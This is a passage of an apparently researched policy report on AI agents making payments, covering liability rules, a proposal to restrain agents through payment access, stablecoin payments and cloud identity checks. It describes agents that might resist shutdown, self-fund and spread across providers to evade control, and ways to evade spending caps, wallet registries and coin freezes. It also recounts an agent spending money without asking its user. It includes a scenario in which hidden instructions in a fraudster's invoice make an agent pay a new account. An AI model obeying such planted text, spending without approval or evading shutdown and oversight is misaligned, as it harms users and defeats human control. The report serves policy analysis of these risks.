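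No court or regulator appears to have chosen between the two readings for AI agents. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation E, began reconsidering who may access financial data as a consumer's representative and whether that person should have to act in the consumer's interest. FBT Gibbons notes that this would not settle what happens when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing. In comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, asked them to watch how consumer law is applied to agents (NCLC, 2026). Mike Lozanoff, head of merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that the rules on agents' errors "are not fully formed yet".

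Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in some form, a company and its bank can agree on a reasonable security procedure for payment orders. If the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. A firm that gives an agent the means to pass that procedure therefore takes on most of the risk of unauthorised payments.

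### Agents outside the system

All these controls depend on the agent using a token. An unregistered agent with the user's ordinary card number can still fill in a checkout form, and the issuer may mistake it for the cardholder. The card's general credit limit and fraud checks still apply, but a $120 limit would exist only in the agent's instructions. An agent can also pay in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money and have no chargeback system.

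The networks mainly respond by making registration attractive. A registered agent should have fewer purchases refused, and merchants can block suspected agents that do not sign their requests. This gives Visa and Mastercard considerable power over which agents can shop easily. The networks write the standards while also competing to be the way agents pay, and FBT Gibbons expects antitrust scrutiny eventually.

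There is little evidence on how the systems perform. Mastercard said that all its US cardholders would be able to use Agent Pay by mid-November 2025, which measures availability rather than use. Visa says its Agentic Ready programme lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. Outsiders cannot learn from either statement how many purchases agents complete, how many payments issuers refuse, or how many sales end in a dispute.

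Wang and colleagues measured how easily software could recognise agents, not whether the agents bought the right things. To learn how often agents make mistakes such as ordering the wrong shoe size, researchers would need to give them many shopping tasks with known correct answers. Running the same tasks with spending limits alone and then with mandates would show how many mistakes each control catches and how many correct purchases it blocks.

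## UK regulators and payments made by personal agents

Anyone in the United States who disputes an agent's purchase has to rely on rules that no court or regulator has clearly applied to agents. British authorities spent much of 2026 on the same problem. They say existing law covers "personal AI agents", which act for consumers, but the Treasury accepts that payment law may not suit these agents well.

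### What the authorities published in 2026

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, payment firms and financial advisers. In its March priorities for the payments sector, it said it was helping the Treasury to modernise payment law and would consider whether agents needed different rules, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. On 6 July the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The Mills Review found that one in five UK adults were open to AI making decisions for them. About 26% trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, though few realised that they would have no formal route to compensation.

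The Treasury consulted on rewriting payment law from 14 July to 6 October. The *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledged that the current regulations predate AI agents and asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change. Also on 14 July, the government accepted the recommendations of an independent report, the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). The plan reports that firms described liability, consent and fraud as the main uncertainties, and it calls for a "trust framework" for agent payments. According to techUK, a trade association, this framework would cover legal liability, "Know Your Agent" checks and authentication between machines.

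The four regulators in the DRCF followed on 30 October with a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers to describe their work and what they expect of firms. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Eight days later the FCA set out its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

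None of these publications changed the law. A dispute over an agent's payment would still depend largely on the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which Parliament approved when only people were likely to make payments.

### Consent and the two-factor check

Under the regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The payer can consent in advance and to a series of payments, in whatever form the payer and the bank have agreed, so the law does not require a person to approve each purchase. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers describes both approving every transaction and letting an agent act within preset limits.

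Strong customer authentication is harder for agents to satisfy. The payer must normally prove their identity with two of three independent factors: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* points out that an agent has no fingerprint and that the exemptions give it little help. For online payments, the check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, so a user cannot scan a finger in advance to approve a payment to a shop the agent has yet to choose.

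Suppose Priya lets an agent spend up to £100 a month from her bank account on household supplies.

| What the agent does | Has Priya consented? | Does the payment need a two-factor check? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays £9 a month for the same soap subscription | Yes, in advance | At the start; the bank can then exempt payments of the same amount to the same payee |
| Orders different amounts from a supermarket she named | Yes, up to £100 | Normally each time, unless the bank lets her list the supermarket as a trusted payee |
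| Buys from an unfamiliar shop because it is cheaper | Yes, if she let the agent choose shops | Normally yes, so the agent has to wait for her |
| Spends £130 in one month | Not to the payment that exceeds the limit | Passing the check would not by itself prove that she consented |

The soap subscription fits the rules well because it is a standing authority with a fixed payee and amount. The purchase from the unfamiliar shop fits badly because the agent cannot authenticate it, even though Priya has consented to it and wanted the agent to find a better price.

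The Treasury is working on both problems. It plans to give payment firms a right to lodge a customer's standing instruction with the bank for a series of payments whose amounts and dates can vary, which would suit the supermarket orders. It has also committed to revoking the statutory authentication rules so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. The Treasury says the current technical standards reduced fraud but made paying too cumbersome for customers, so it would have made this change even without agents.

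Pinsent Masons suggests that the new rules could split authorisation into two stages. The user would approve the agent's limits once, and someone would then check that each payment stayed within them. A bank could check that a payment was within the £100 limit, but it couldn't check what the agent bought, such as whether the shoes were the right size. Pinsent Masons thinks the company that deploys the agent, which can see the order, may have to take some responsibility for the second stage.

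### When the agent's provider needs a licence

The company behind Priya's agent may itself need the FCA's permission to operate, depending on what the agent does for her. An agent that only compares the price of detergent probably stays outside financial regulation. If it starts transfers from her bank account, the company is probably providing a payment initiation service, which requires authorisation. If it arranges a loan for a washing machine, the company may be acting as a credit broker. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial promotions, information services and financial advice among the other activities that may need approval.

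*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a firm does not escape this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need a licence. The Payment Services Regulations do exempt companies that only give technical support to payment services and never hold the money. But the exemption does not cover payment initiation, so it would not help a company whose agent moves Priya's money on her instructions.

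A product can also come to need a licence after launch, for example if the developer adds a payment feature. A user may also connect a general-purpose agent to a bank's website without the developer having planned for it, and it is unclear whether the developer is then providing a payment service. The FCA says it will keep assessing products as they change.

Advice raises a similar difficulty because financial regulation is lighter for general information than for a recommendation suited to one person's circumstances. A chatbot that remembers Priya's salary and debts can move from one to the other within a conversation. The FCA accepts that this personal context makes the legal questions harder. Mills recommended that the FCA spend three to six months reviewing the "regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities that need its permission and those that do not.

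The adoption plan presents this partly as a matter of fairness, because banks face strict duties that general-purpose AI tools offering similar help do not. A start-up could reply that the cost of a licence would leave the market to banks and large technology companies. The FCA offers help with testing through its AI Lab, but a company that moves customers' money should expect some supervision. Licensing also gives the FCA a firm it can question and sanction, and providing payment services without permission is a criminal offence. Licensing is much less effective for an open-source agent that Priya runs on her own laptop, because no company is providing her with a service.

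### Each bank decides whether to accept agents

The FCA has asked banks and other firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create. It has not required banks to accept these payments or banned them from doing so. Each bank therefore decides for itself, and Priya's agent might work at one bank and fail at another. The main risk for a bank that refuses agents is that it may lose some customers.

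Two existing duties limit that choice. The Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and Freshfields (2026) asks whether this effectively obliges a bank to accommodate customers who want autonomous payments. The FCA has not said that it does. The same duty also requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, so a bank worried about fraud can cite it to justify refusing such payments.

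Open Banking, the system through which customers share access to their bank accounts with other firms, limits banks more directly. A bank must let a regulated payment initiation firm start payments if the customer consents, and it needs a specific reason, such as suspected fraud, to block that firm. An agent's provider could therefore gain a right of access that unlicensed rivals lack by obtaining the right licence. The licence resembles registration under Warner's bill, except that the British right already exists.

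That access is currently free, and a bank cannot insist on a contract first. The Treasury is considering whether to let banks charge firms that make very large numbers of requests. It does not mention agents in this context, but an agent that checks prices and balances all day could easily become a heavy user.

A bank also has to know when it is dealing with an agent. The FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise one, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. But the UK does not currently define agent identity, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Until that framework exists, a bank can refuse agents that identify themselves as agents, but it may mistake an agent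 using Priya's own login for Priya.

### When a fraudster deceives the agent

Banks have good reason to worry about liability. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December 2026 by the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a very small business that uses an agent to pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details. The agent sends the money to the new account without the owner clicking on anything or approving the payment.

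The owner could try to recover the money in two ways. One is to argue that the payment was unauthorised, in which case the bank would have to refund it promptly. The bank would reply that the owner had deliberately given the agent authority to pay invoices. But according to RUSI's analysis, permission to pay a supplier at verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose who receives the money. The owner's argument is strong if the instructions covered only known suppliers, but most people who set up an agent will not have been that precise.

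The other way is to claim under the scheme for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks a victim into sending them a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for most such losses. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, up to £85,000 per claim. Victims recovered £112 million in the first nine months, according to Middleton, Kopra and French in *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*. But the rules define the fraud as dishonest conduct that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and in the invoice case the fraudster deceived only the software.

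The owner may therefore have no claim under either scheme, because one excludes payments the owner authorised and the other requires that the owner was deceived. According to an analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), related concepts such as reasonable care and gross negligence also assume human behaviour. A bank may normally refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring clear warnings. If an agent ignores a warning that the name on an account does not match the supplier's, it is hard to say whose negligence that is.

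There is a reasonable argument for reading the APP rules more broadly. The fraudster wanted the owner's money and used the agent to get it, much as a forger might deceive an owner through an employee. The Fraud Act 2006 addressed a similar point in criminal law by allowing for false representations made to a machine. The reimbursement rules have no such clause, and adding one would be simpler than waiting for a court to interpret "consumer" more broadly.

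RUSI's invoice is hypothetical, but fraudsters already reach people through AI tools. After the shoe chain Russell & Bromley collapsed in January 2026, criminals set up copies of its closed website, and the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT included some of them in answers to shoppers. A person who paid one of these sites by bank transfer could probably claim reimbursement as a deceived consumer. Someone whose agent found and paid the same site on its own would have a weaker claim, despite having had less chance to notice the fraud. Such cases are probably still rare. The retailer John Lewis says searches from AI agents have reached 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

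### Who should bear the loss

The case for leaving the loss with the user is that the user chose the agent, set its limits and benefits from its convenience. Making users bear the loss also discourages false claims. Hogan Lovells warns that customers could blame their agent for payments they regret, and that agents could help dishonest customers make refund claims in bulk. But ordinary users cannot inspect an agent for weaknesses, and they could be sure of avoiding the risk only by approving every payment.

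Banks are better able to absorb losses and to detect suspicious transfers. The receiving bank holds the fraudster's account, which is a good reason for the current scheme to make it pay half. A recent change in the law lets banks delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect APP fraud and need time to contact the customer. This is one of the few existing controls that put a person back in the process after an agent has acted. The objection to making banks pay is that they did not choose the agent and cannot repair it. If they had to cover every loss, many would probably use their freedom to refuse agents altogether.

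The provider can repair the agent, so the argument for charging providers for wrong purchases applies here too. Pinsent Masons raises the possibility of holding the developer responsible if the security weakness was in its product. But one company may supply the model, another the app and a third the digital wallet. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that each may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, leaving the user with contracts that each place responsibility on someone else. A small provider might also be unable to pay.

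The best arrangement is probably for the bank to refund the customer first and then recover the money from the agent's provider if the agent was at fault. The customer would not have to work out which company's software had failed, and the provider would have a financial reason to fix it. UK law already works roughly this way when an unauthorised payment goes through a licensed payment initiation firm. The bank refunds the customer, and the firm, if responsible, compensates the bank. These firms must also carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. Extending this to payments made by deceived agents would require legislation, because the current rule does not cover payments that count as authorised. Banks would also still need good records to reject false claims.

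### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing the payment law that the British regulations derive from. The European Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in June 2023, before consumers had shopping agents. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and the Treasury's consultation still described it as provisional in July 2026.

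The agreement keeps strong customer authentication in EU legislation, while the UK intends to leave the details to the FCA. The UK's approach should make the rules easier to adapt to agents, but also easier to weaken without a vote in Parliament.

The EU's new right to a refund for fraud mainly protects customers deceived by someone pretending to be their bank. It is narrower than the British scheme and would not cover a false supplier's invoice, whether it fooled a person or an agent. Banks would also be liable if they lacked proper fraud prevention. The agreement goes further than British law by making online platforms reimburse banks for refunded losses if they knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Lawmakers wrote that rule with social networks and other hosts of content in mind. If it also applied to AI assistants, a company could have to pay when its assistant kept recommending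 a fraudulent copy of a shoe shop after a warning.

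## The proposal to control agents through their access to money

Payment law in Britain and the EU mostly settles who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, has suggested going further and using the payment system to restrain AI agents that people might be unable to control by other means. The suggestion appeared in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish personal views. It is not Bank policy, and no regulator appears to have adopted it.

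### Five measures

Denton worries that a capable agent might resist shutdown, and that an agent running across several cloud services and countries has no single off switch. But payment firms could refuse its money wherever it runs. The post lists five possible measures without working them out in detail.

| Measure | How it might work |
|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of wallets that agents control | A named person or company answers for each wallet |
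| Closer management of payment interfaces | A bank accepts agents only through a channel that identifies them |
| Limits on purpose, number of payments or value | An agent may buy office supplies for up to $200 a day |
| Flagging and escalation of unusual activity | A sudden burst of payments waits for a person to review it |
| Powers, prepared in advance, to deny service | In an emergency, payment firms stop a specified group of agents |

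A wallet in this sense could be a bank account, a card or a store of cryptocurrency. Agents would work under tighter rules than people, who would keep their present freedom over their own money. Denton suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency powers where financial stability was at risk, and that a consumer regulator could keep the register. Card issuers can already enforce a spending limit on an agent token, but the user sets that limit. Someone who sends out an agent to commit fraud will not choose a low limit, so a compulsory one would add some protection.

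### What agents need money for

The proposal builds on an idea from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that make a trained model much more capable without much extra computing power. Giving a model tools is one example. Money is an especially versatile tool, because an agent can use it to hire people, advertise, or pay for more copies of itself. Denton uses "reversible unhobbling" to mean granting access to such tools in a form that someone can later withdraw. If agents turn out to be safer than people feared, regulators can relax the limits.

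However, cutting off an agent's access to money does not reverse purchases it has already made, such as a year of prepaid server time.

Denton also claims that AI systems "without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. This is plausible for actions that require an agent to buy something. But sending messages, posting from free accounts and breaking into computers cost little or nothing. Someone else can also pay for what the agent needs, as when a gang that uses an agent for fraud pays the model's provider with its own card. The agent then needs no wallet. The measures would work best against an agent that holds and spends money itself.

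### The arithmetic of a spending cap

If a regulator limits each agent's wallet to $200 a day, one wallet can spend $6,000 in 30 days, but someone who controls 500 wallets can spend $3 million without exceeding the limit on any of them. The limit restrains that person only if the regulator applies it to their total spending, so that all 500 wallets share $200 a day.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a model with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour. At that price, a wallet limited to $200 a day could keep eight copies running around the clock, and 500 such wallets could support more than 4,000. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop a shop's purchasing agent from placing an ordinary $5,000 order, so regulators would need different limits for different uses. A cap would not catch small mistakes either. Denton recalls that OpenAI's Operator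 agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist using it.

The proposal therefore depends on tying each wallet to whoever controls it. Requiring an identity check to register a wallet would help, but people could rent out their names, as they could a personhood credential. If a name rented for $100 a month, that would add less than 2% to the cost of spending a full $6,000 monthly allowance.

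Investigators could instead infer common control from behaviour, for instance when 500 wallets draw money from the same source. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is unreliable for crypto wallets. A company that hosts agents may fund all its customers' wallets from one account, so the wallets of hundreds of unrelated customers can appear to have a single controller.

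### Cutting off the sellers behind spam

Denton argues that enforcement can be imperfect as long as it makes unwanted activity difficult enough. Earlier attempts to stop online businesses by blocking their payments provide some evidence on this.

The best-studied attempt concerned spam email advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They identified the sales organisations behind the sites, bought goods from them and traced which banks received the money. The 76 purchases for which they obtained bank records went through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam advertising them.

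The sellers could easily replace most of their other suppliers. A new web address cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payments were the weakest point in the business but had not yet seen anyone attack it.

Brand owners soon bought goods from the sites, identified the sellers' accounts and complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close those accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by placing their own orders with 25 pharmacy and 15 software operations over two years. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded, with payments going through 30 banks. The researchers then examined what happened after a seller stopped using a particular merchant account.

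| Result of later purchases | 185 accounts with no known complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to other banks, but these figures don't show that complaints put many more sellers out of business. The difference was larger for software, where purchases stopped after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. For pharmacies, purchases stopped slightly less often after accounts with complaints. The numbers are small, and brand owners did not choose their targets at random.

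Other evidence suggests that the software campaign succeeded. One operation told its salespeople that it was closing and that its bank had stopped working. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed, although at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products. McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to one manufacturer, which persistently pursued every seller and every new account. Banks also withheld part of a seller's income to cover refunds, so a seller forced to change banks could lose more than $1 million.

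The pharmacies adapted better. Some demanded identity documents to screen out investigators, which also drove away genuine customers. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, or disguised sales as cosmetics or groceries. The share of pharmacy payments carrying the wrong business category rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by the end of the study.

*Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes intermediaries that later made a business of keeping card payments working for sellers of counterfeits. According to a report carried by WUSF (2016), McCoy traced 97% of the counterfeit sales examined to three large Chinese banks, yet shops that lost their accounts often reappeared at the same bank. Visa fined banks up to $200,000 for repeat offences, but it depended on the banks for access to a huge market and could not press them too hard, which limited the usefulness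 of payment controls.

Spam merchants also differ from most AI agents because they had to collect money from ordinary cardholders, which required a merchant account. An agent mainly spends money, so it needs only a seller willing to accept whatever form of payment it has. The studies therefore support controls on an agent that runs a fraudulent shop more strongly than controls on one that buys computing time.

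### Online gambling after 2006

The American campaign against online gambling shows that payments can shift to other channels when a government restricts them. In October 2006 Congress made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. Large publicly traded companies such as PartyGaming left the US market. According to the website Gambling and the Law, their American customers moved to privately owned poker sites and had to look for other ways to pay when the payment firm FirePay withdrew.

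Most banks and card issuers would not knowingly process these payments. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that the poker companies disguised the payments as purchases from hundreds of fictitious shops selling things like jewellery and golf balls. When banks discovered the accounts, the companies allegedly turned to small banks in financial trouble. One bank in Utah agreed to handle poker payments in return for a $10 million investment.

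Vixio's *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment* reports that offshore gambling continued largely without interruption until April 2011. That month prosecutors charged eleven people, seized five web addresses, obtained an order freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries and sought at least $3 billion. Payment controls had inconvenienced the business for four and a half years, but only a criminal case against identifiable people closed the main poker sites. Prosecutors might have no such person to charge if an agent's controller had disappeared or used a false name.

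### How an agent pays in stablecoins

Neither spam merchants nor poker companies had a good substitute for cards and banks. McCoy and colleagues found that some software sellers tried Bitcoin without success because ordinary customers did not use it. An agent buying from other software doesn't need ordinary customers to use Bitcoin.

Whoever holds the secret cryptographic key to a crypto wallet can spend the money in it, so an agent's software can pay without a bank account. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, contrasts this with conventional finance, where an agent must open an account and pass identity checks before it can be a party to a transaction. Agents normally use stablecoins to avoid the price swings of other cryptocurrencies.

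Cloudflare and the crypto exchange Coinbase developed x402, the most widely used system for such payments. Suppose an agent requests a company record that costs one cent. The seller's server replies with the price and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent's software signs an authorisation to pay and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee. The server then sends the record. The agent doesn't need a card or an account with the seller, and no person has to approve the purchase.

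The system suits very small payments. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that a fixed card fee would cost more than the record.

### Who can stop a stablecoin payment

A blockchain has no central bank or card network, but several companies can still obstruct the payment.

| Gatekeeper | What it can do | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the coins at an address | Move the money earlier, or hold a currency with no issuer |
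| Facilitator | Decline to submit the payment | Use another facilitator |
| Exchange | Check identity before changing coins into bank money | Earn and spend only in crypto |
| Seller | Refuse the customer or ask for identification | Buy elsewhere |

The stablecoin issuer has the most power. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain monitoring company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin from the American company Circle. Denton expected decentralised finance to develop such concentrations. Circle can freeze the USDC in a crypto wallet so that it can't be spent, even though, as Qu and colleagues say, nobody can disable the wallet itself at the level of the underlying protocol.

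Circle's terms allow it to freeze coins at blocked addresses. Its larger rival Tether froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). Under the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, issuers must be technically able to freeze coins and must obey lawful orders to do so. An order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, so it could not simply cover "all AI agents". The Act takes effect in January 2027 at the latest.

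Issuers often freeze addresses too late. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counts 2,418 blocked addresses for Tether's coin and 341 for USDC. Issuers froze more than $1.5 billion at the addresses it analysed, but many of these were almost empty when they were blocked. *StableAML* (2026) cites a higher total of over $5 billion for the two coins. An agent that spreads its money over many wallets and spends it quickly would leave little to freeze. It could also exchange USDC for bitcoin, which no company can freeze, but it could then buy from fewer sellers because nearly all those in the x402 catalogue ask for USDC.

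Denton's main answer to crypto is that most important purchases still require ordinary money. An agent that wants to turn coins into dollars, for example to pay a contractor, generally has to use an exchange that checks identity. But an agent that both earns and spends stablecoins never needs an exchange. The GENIUS Act does not fill this gap, because it requires issuers to identify their own account holders, not everyone who later receives a coin. In September 2026, members of a House committee pressed Circle on what identity controls should apply when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

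### How much agents buy this way

An agent can already use cryptocurrency to buy data, access to language models and some computing time. Some sellers of these services do not check identity, so an agent that pays them in a currency without an issuer may avoid control by both sellers and issuers.

The sums that agents pay are still small. Hodge counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026. Removing payments that looked artificial, such as those from a wallet to itself, left roughly half. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that half, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from AI agents. The range is wide because a simple script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge also assumed that agents make varied purchases, so the estimate may miss agents that buy the same thing repeatedly.

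Ling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They traced how money moved between wallets in 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402. They found that at least 54% of the value was fictitious, mostly because it circulated within closed groups. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service they could name, so genuine demand lies between that figure and $20.3 million. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026.

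These figures support Denton's view that crypto does not yet offer agents a substitute for the ordinary economy. A spending cap would also be a poor way to control this market, because the average paying wallet in Ling and colleagues' data moved about $90 in 280 days, far below $200 a day. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to reach nearly all thresholds based on value, but numerous enough to exceed nearly all those based on number. Monitoring would have to rely on unusual numbers of payments, which would flag many harmless scripts.

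### Whether an agent could support itself

Using cryptocurrency to avoid financial controls would matter most for an agent that no longer needed a human sponsor. Qu and colleagues call such a system a "self-sovereign agent". It would earn enough to cover its running costs, start new copies faster than others could shut them down, and adapt when a service blocked it.

The first condition can be hard to meet. One developer reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At a dollar an hour, a week of continuous model use would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since that 2025 result, so it is weak evidence about what they could earn now.

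The best-known attempt was an agent called Terminal of Truths, which made its money by promoting a joke cryptocurrency. The value of its wallet rose above $1 million (*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, 2025). Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on issuing these coins, which leaves them vulnerable to changes in platforms' policies.

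Having money would not by itself make an agent hard to stop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that whoever administers the agent's servers can still shut it down, however much money it has. The agent would also have to keep finding companies willing to rent it new servers. Qu and colleagues reply that it could spread across providers and countries, and conclude that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably right, but reducing prevalence would still help considerably. A few agents funded by small crypto payments would be much easier to monitor than thousands with ordinary bank accounts, though even one could do serious harm if it were capable enough.

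### Use against lawful people

A system that can cut off a dangerous agent's money can also cut off a lawful person's. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered them to, and prosecutors had not charged WikiLeaks with a crime. The organisation said it lost 95% of its revenue. It began accepting Bitcoin in 2011. In 2013, more than two years after the cutoff, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing donations.

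*Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) describes similar pressure in the campaign against piracy and counterfeits. After copyright and trademark owners failed to persuade Congress or the courts to make payment firms police their customers, the White House helped secure the firms' cooperation through a voluntary agreement. A review on the law site Jotwell describes the firms as submitting to "unseen authority of questionable legitimacy". The complaints that McCoy and colleagues studied relied on the same arrangements, so the most encouraging evidence for payment controls comes partly from a campaign that bypassed ordinary lawmaking.

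American policy has since moved against informal pressure of this kind. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which directed regulators to stop discouraging banks from serving customers who might damage the bank's reputation, and to look for banks that had refused people over their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. A uniform spending limit on agents would probably be compatible with the order, but cutting off the agents of a gun dealer or a campaign group because officials disliked their owners would not be. The order is not a lasting safeguard, because a later president could revoke it.

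Denton's proposal partly avoids the objection, because its limits would apply to agents and leave people's own accounts alone. WikiLeaks' donors could still have paid by hand. This protection would weaken as people came to rely on agents, especially people whose disabilities make ordinary websites hard to use. It would also fail if a bank mistook payments made by a person or a simple script for an agent's.

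Legislation could reduce the danger by specifying the grounds for denying service and requiring the authorities to name the wallets concerned. An emergency block could expire after a few days unless a court extended it, so the authorities could act quickly without leaving the owner to contest the block for years. The register raises a separate problem that no appeal could fix. Applying a cap to each controller would require a record of which people use agents and which wallets belong to them, and a government could use that record for other purposes.

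## US cloud rules: who may rent computing power

An agent with its own money still needs a computer to run on. Unless it works on its user's machine, somebody rents that computer from a cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or a small hosting firm. The provider can switch the computer off. In January 2024, US officials proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Since 19 November 2026, the US has restricted the bulk supply of computing power to companies from China and some other countries. Both measures were responses to worries about foreign hackers and rival states, so neither fits AI agents very well.

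### What a provider sells and what it sees

The industry calls rented computing power "infrastructure as a service". The customer rents a server by the hour or month, runs any software on it and stores files there, while the provider maintains the hardware. A small server with no AI chip is enough for most agents, because the model runs on the computers of a company such as OpenAI. The rented server runs the scaffolding and keeps the agent's records, and it can cost a few dollars a month.

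An agent can also run on an open-weight model copied onto rented AI chips. No model provider can then cut the agent off, and the cloud provider may be the only company that can stop it directly.

Cloud providers told the US Department of Commerce that they had no uniform set of information to collect from new customers, but that they normally required an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Once an account is open, the provider can see how many machines the customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes to which internet addresses. It does not usually look at the content, because contracts, privacy law and encryption limit its access.

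Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers can tell from information they already hold whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used. This information would not show what the running model is doing. For example, the firm hosting the scaffolding for the Lisbon booking would see a small server exchanging data with a model company, an airline and an email service. A price-comparison script or a fraudster's agent could produce much the same pattern.

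### The proposal to identify foreign customers

Hackers abroad often rent American servers, use them for an attack and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that keep no record of their customers, so the police have nobody to send a court order to. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks. The order lists records to keep, including the customer's name and address, the source of payment (including any crypto wallet address) and the internet addresses used to reach the account.

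President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 added a duty to report large training runs. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, proposed a single rule to carry out both orders.

If a company in Vietnam wanted to rent servers in Oregon, the proposal would require the provider to verify the company's identity and keep records, using a procedure suited to the provider's size and risks. If the company used the servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have to report the company's identity and the training run to the government. A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have to make the same checks and reports, and its American supplier would have to stop doing business with it if it did not report.

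After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could also bar or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of abuse, or by people in a country where such abuse was common. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

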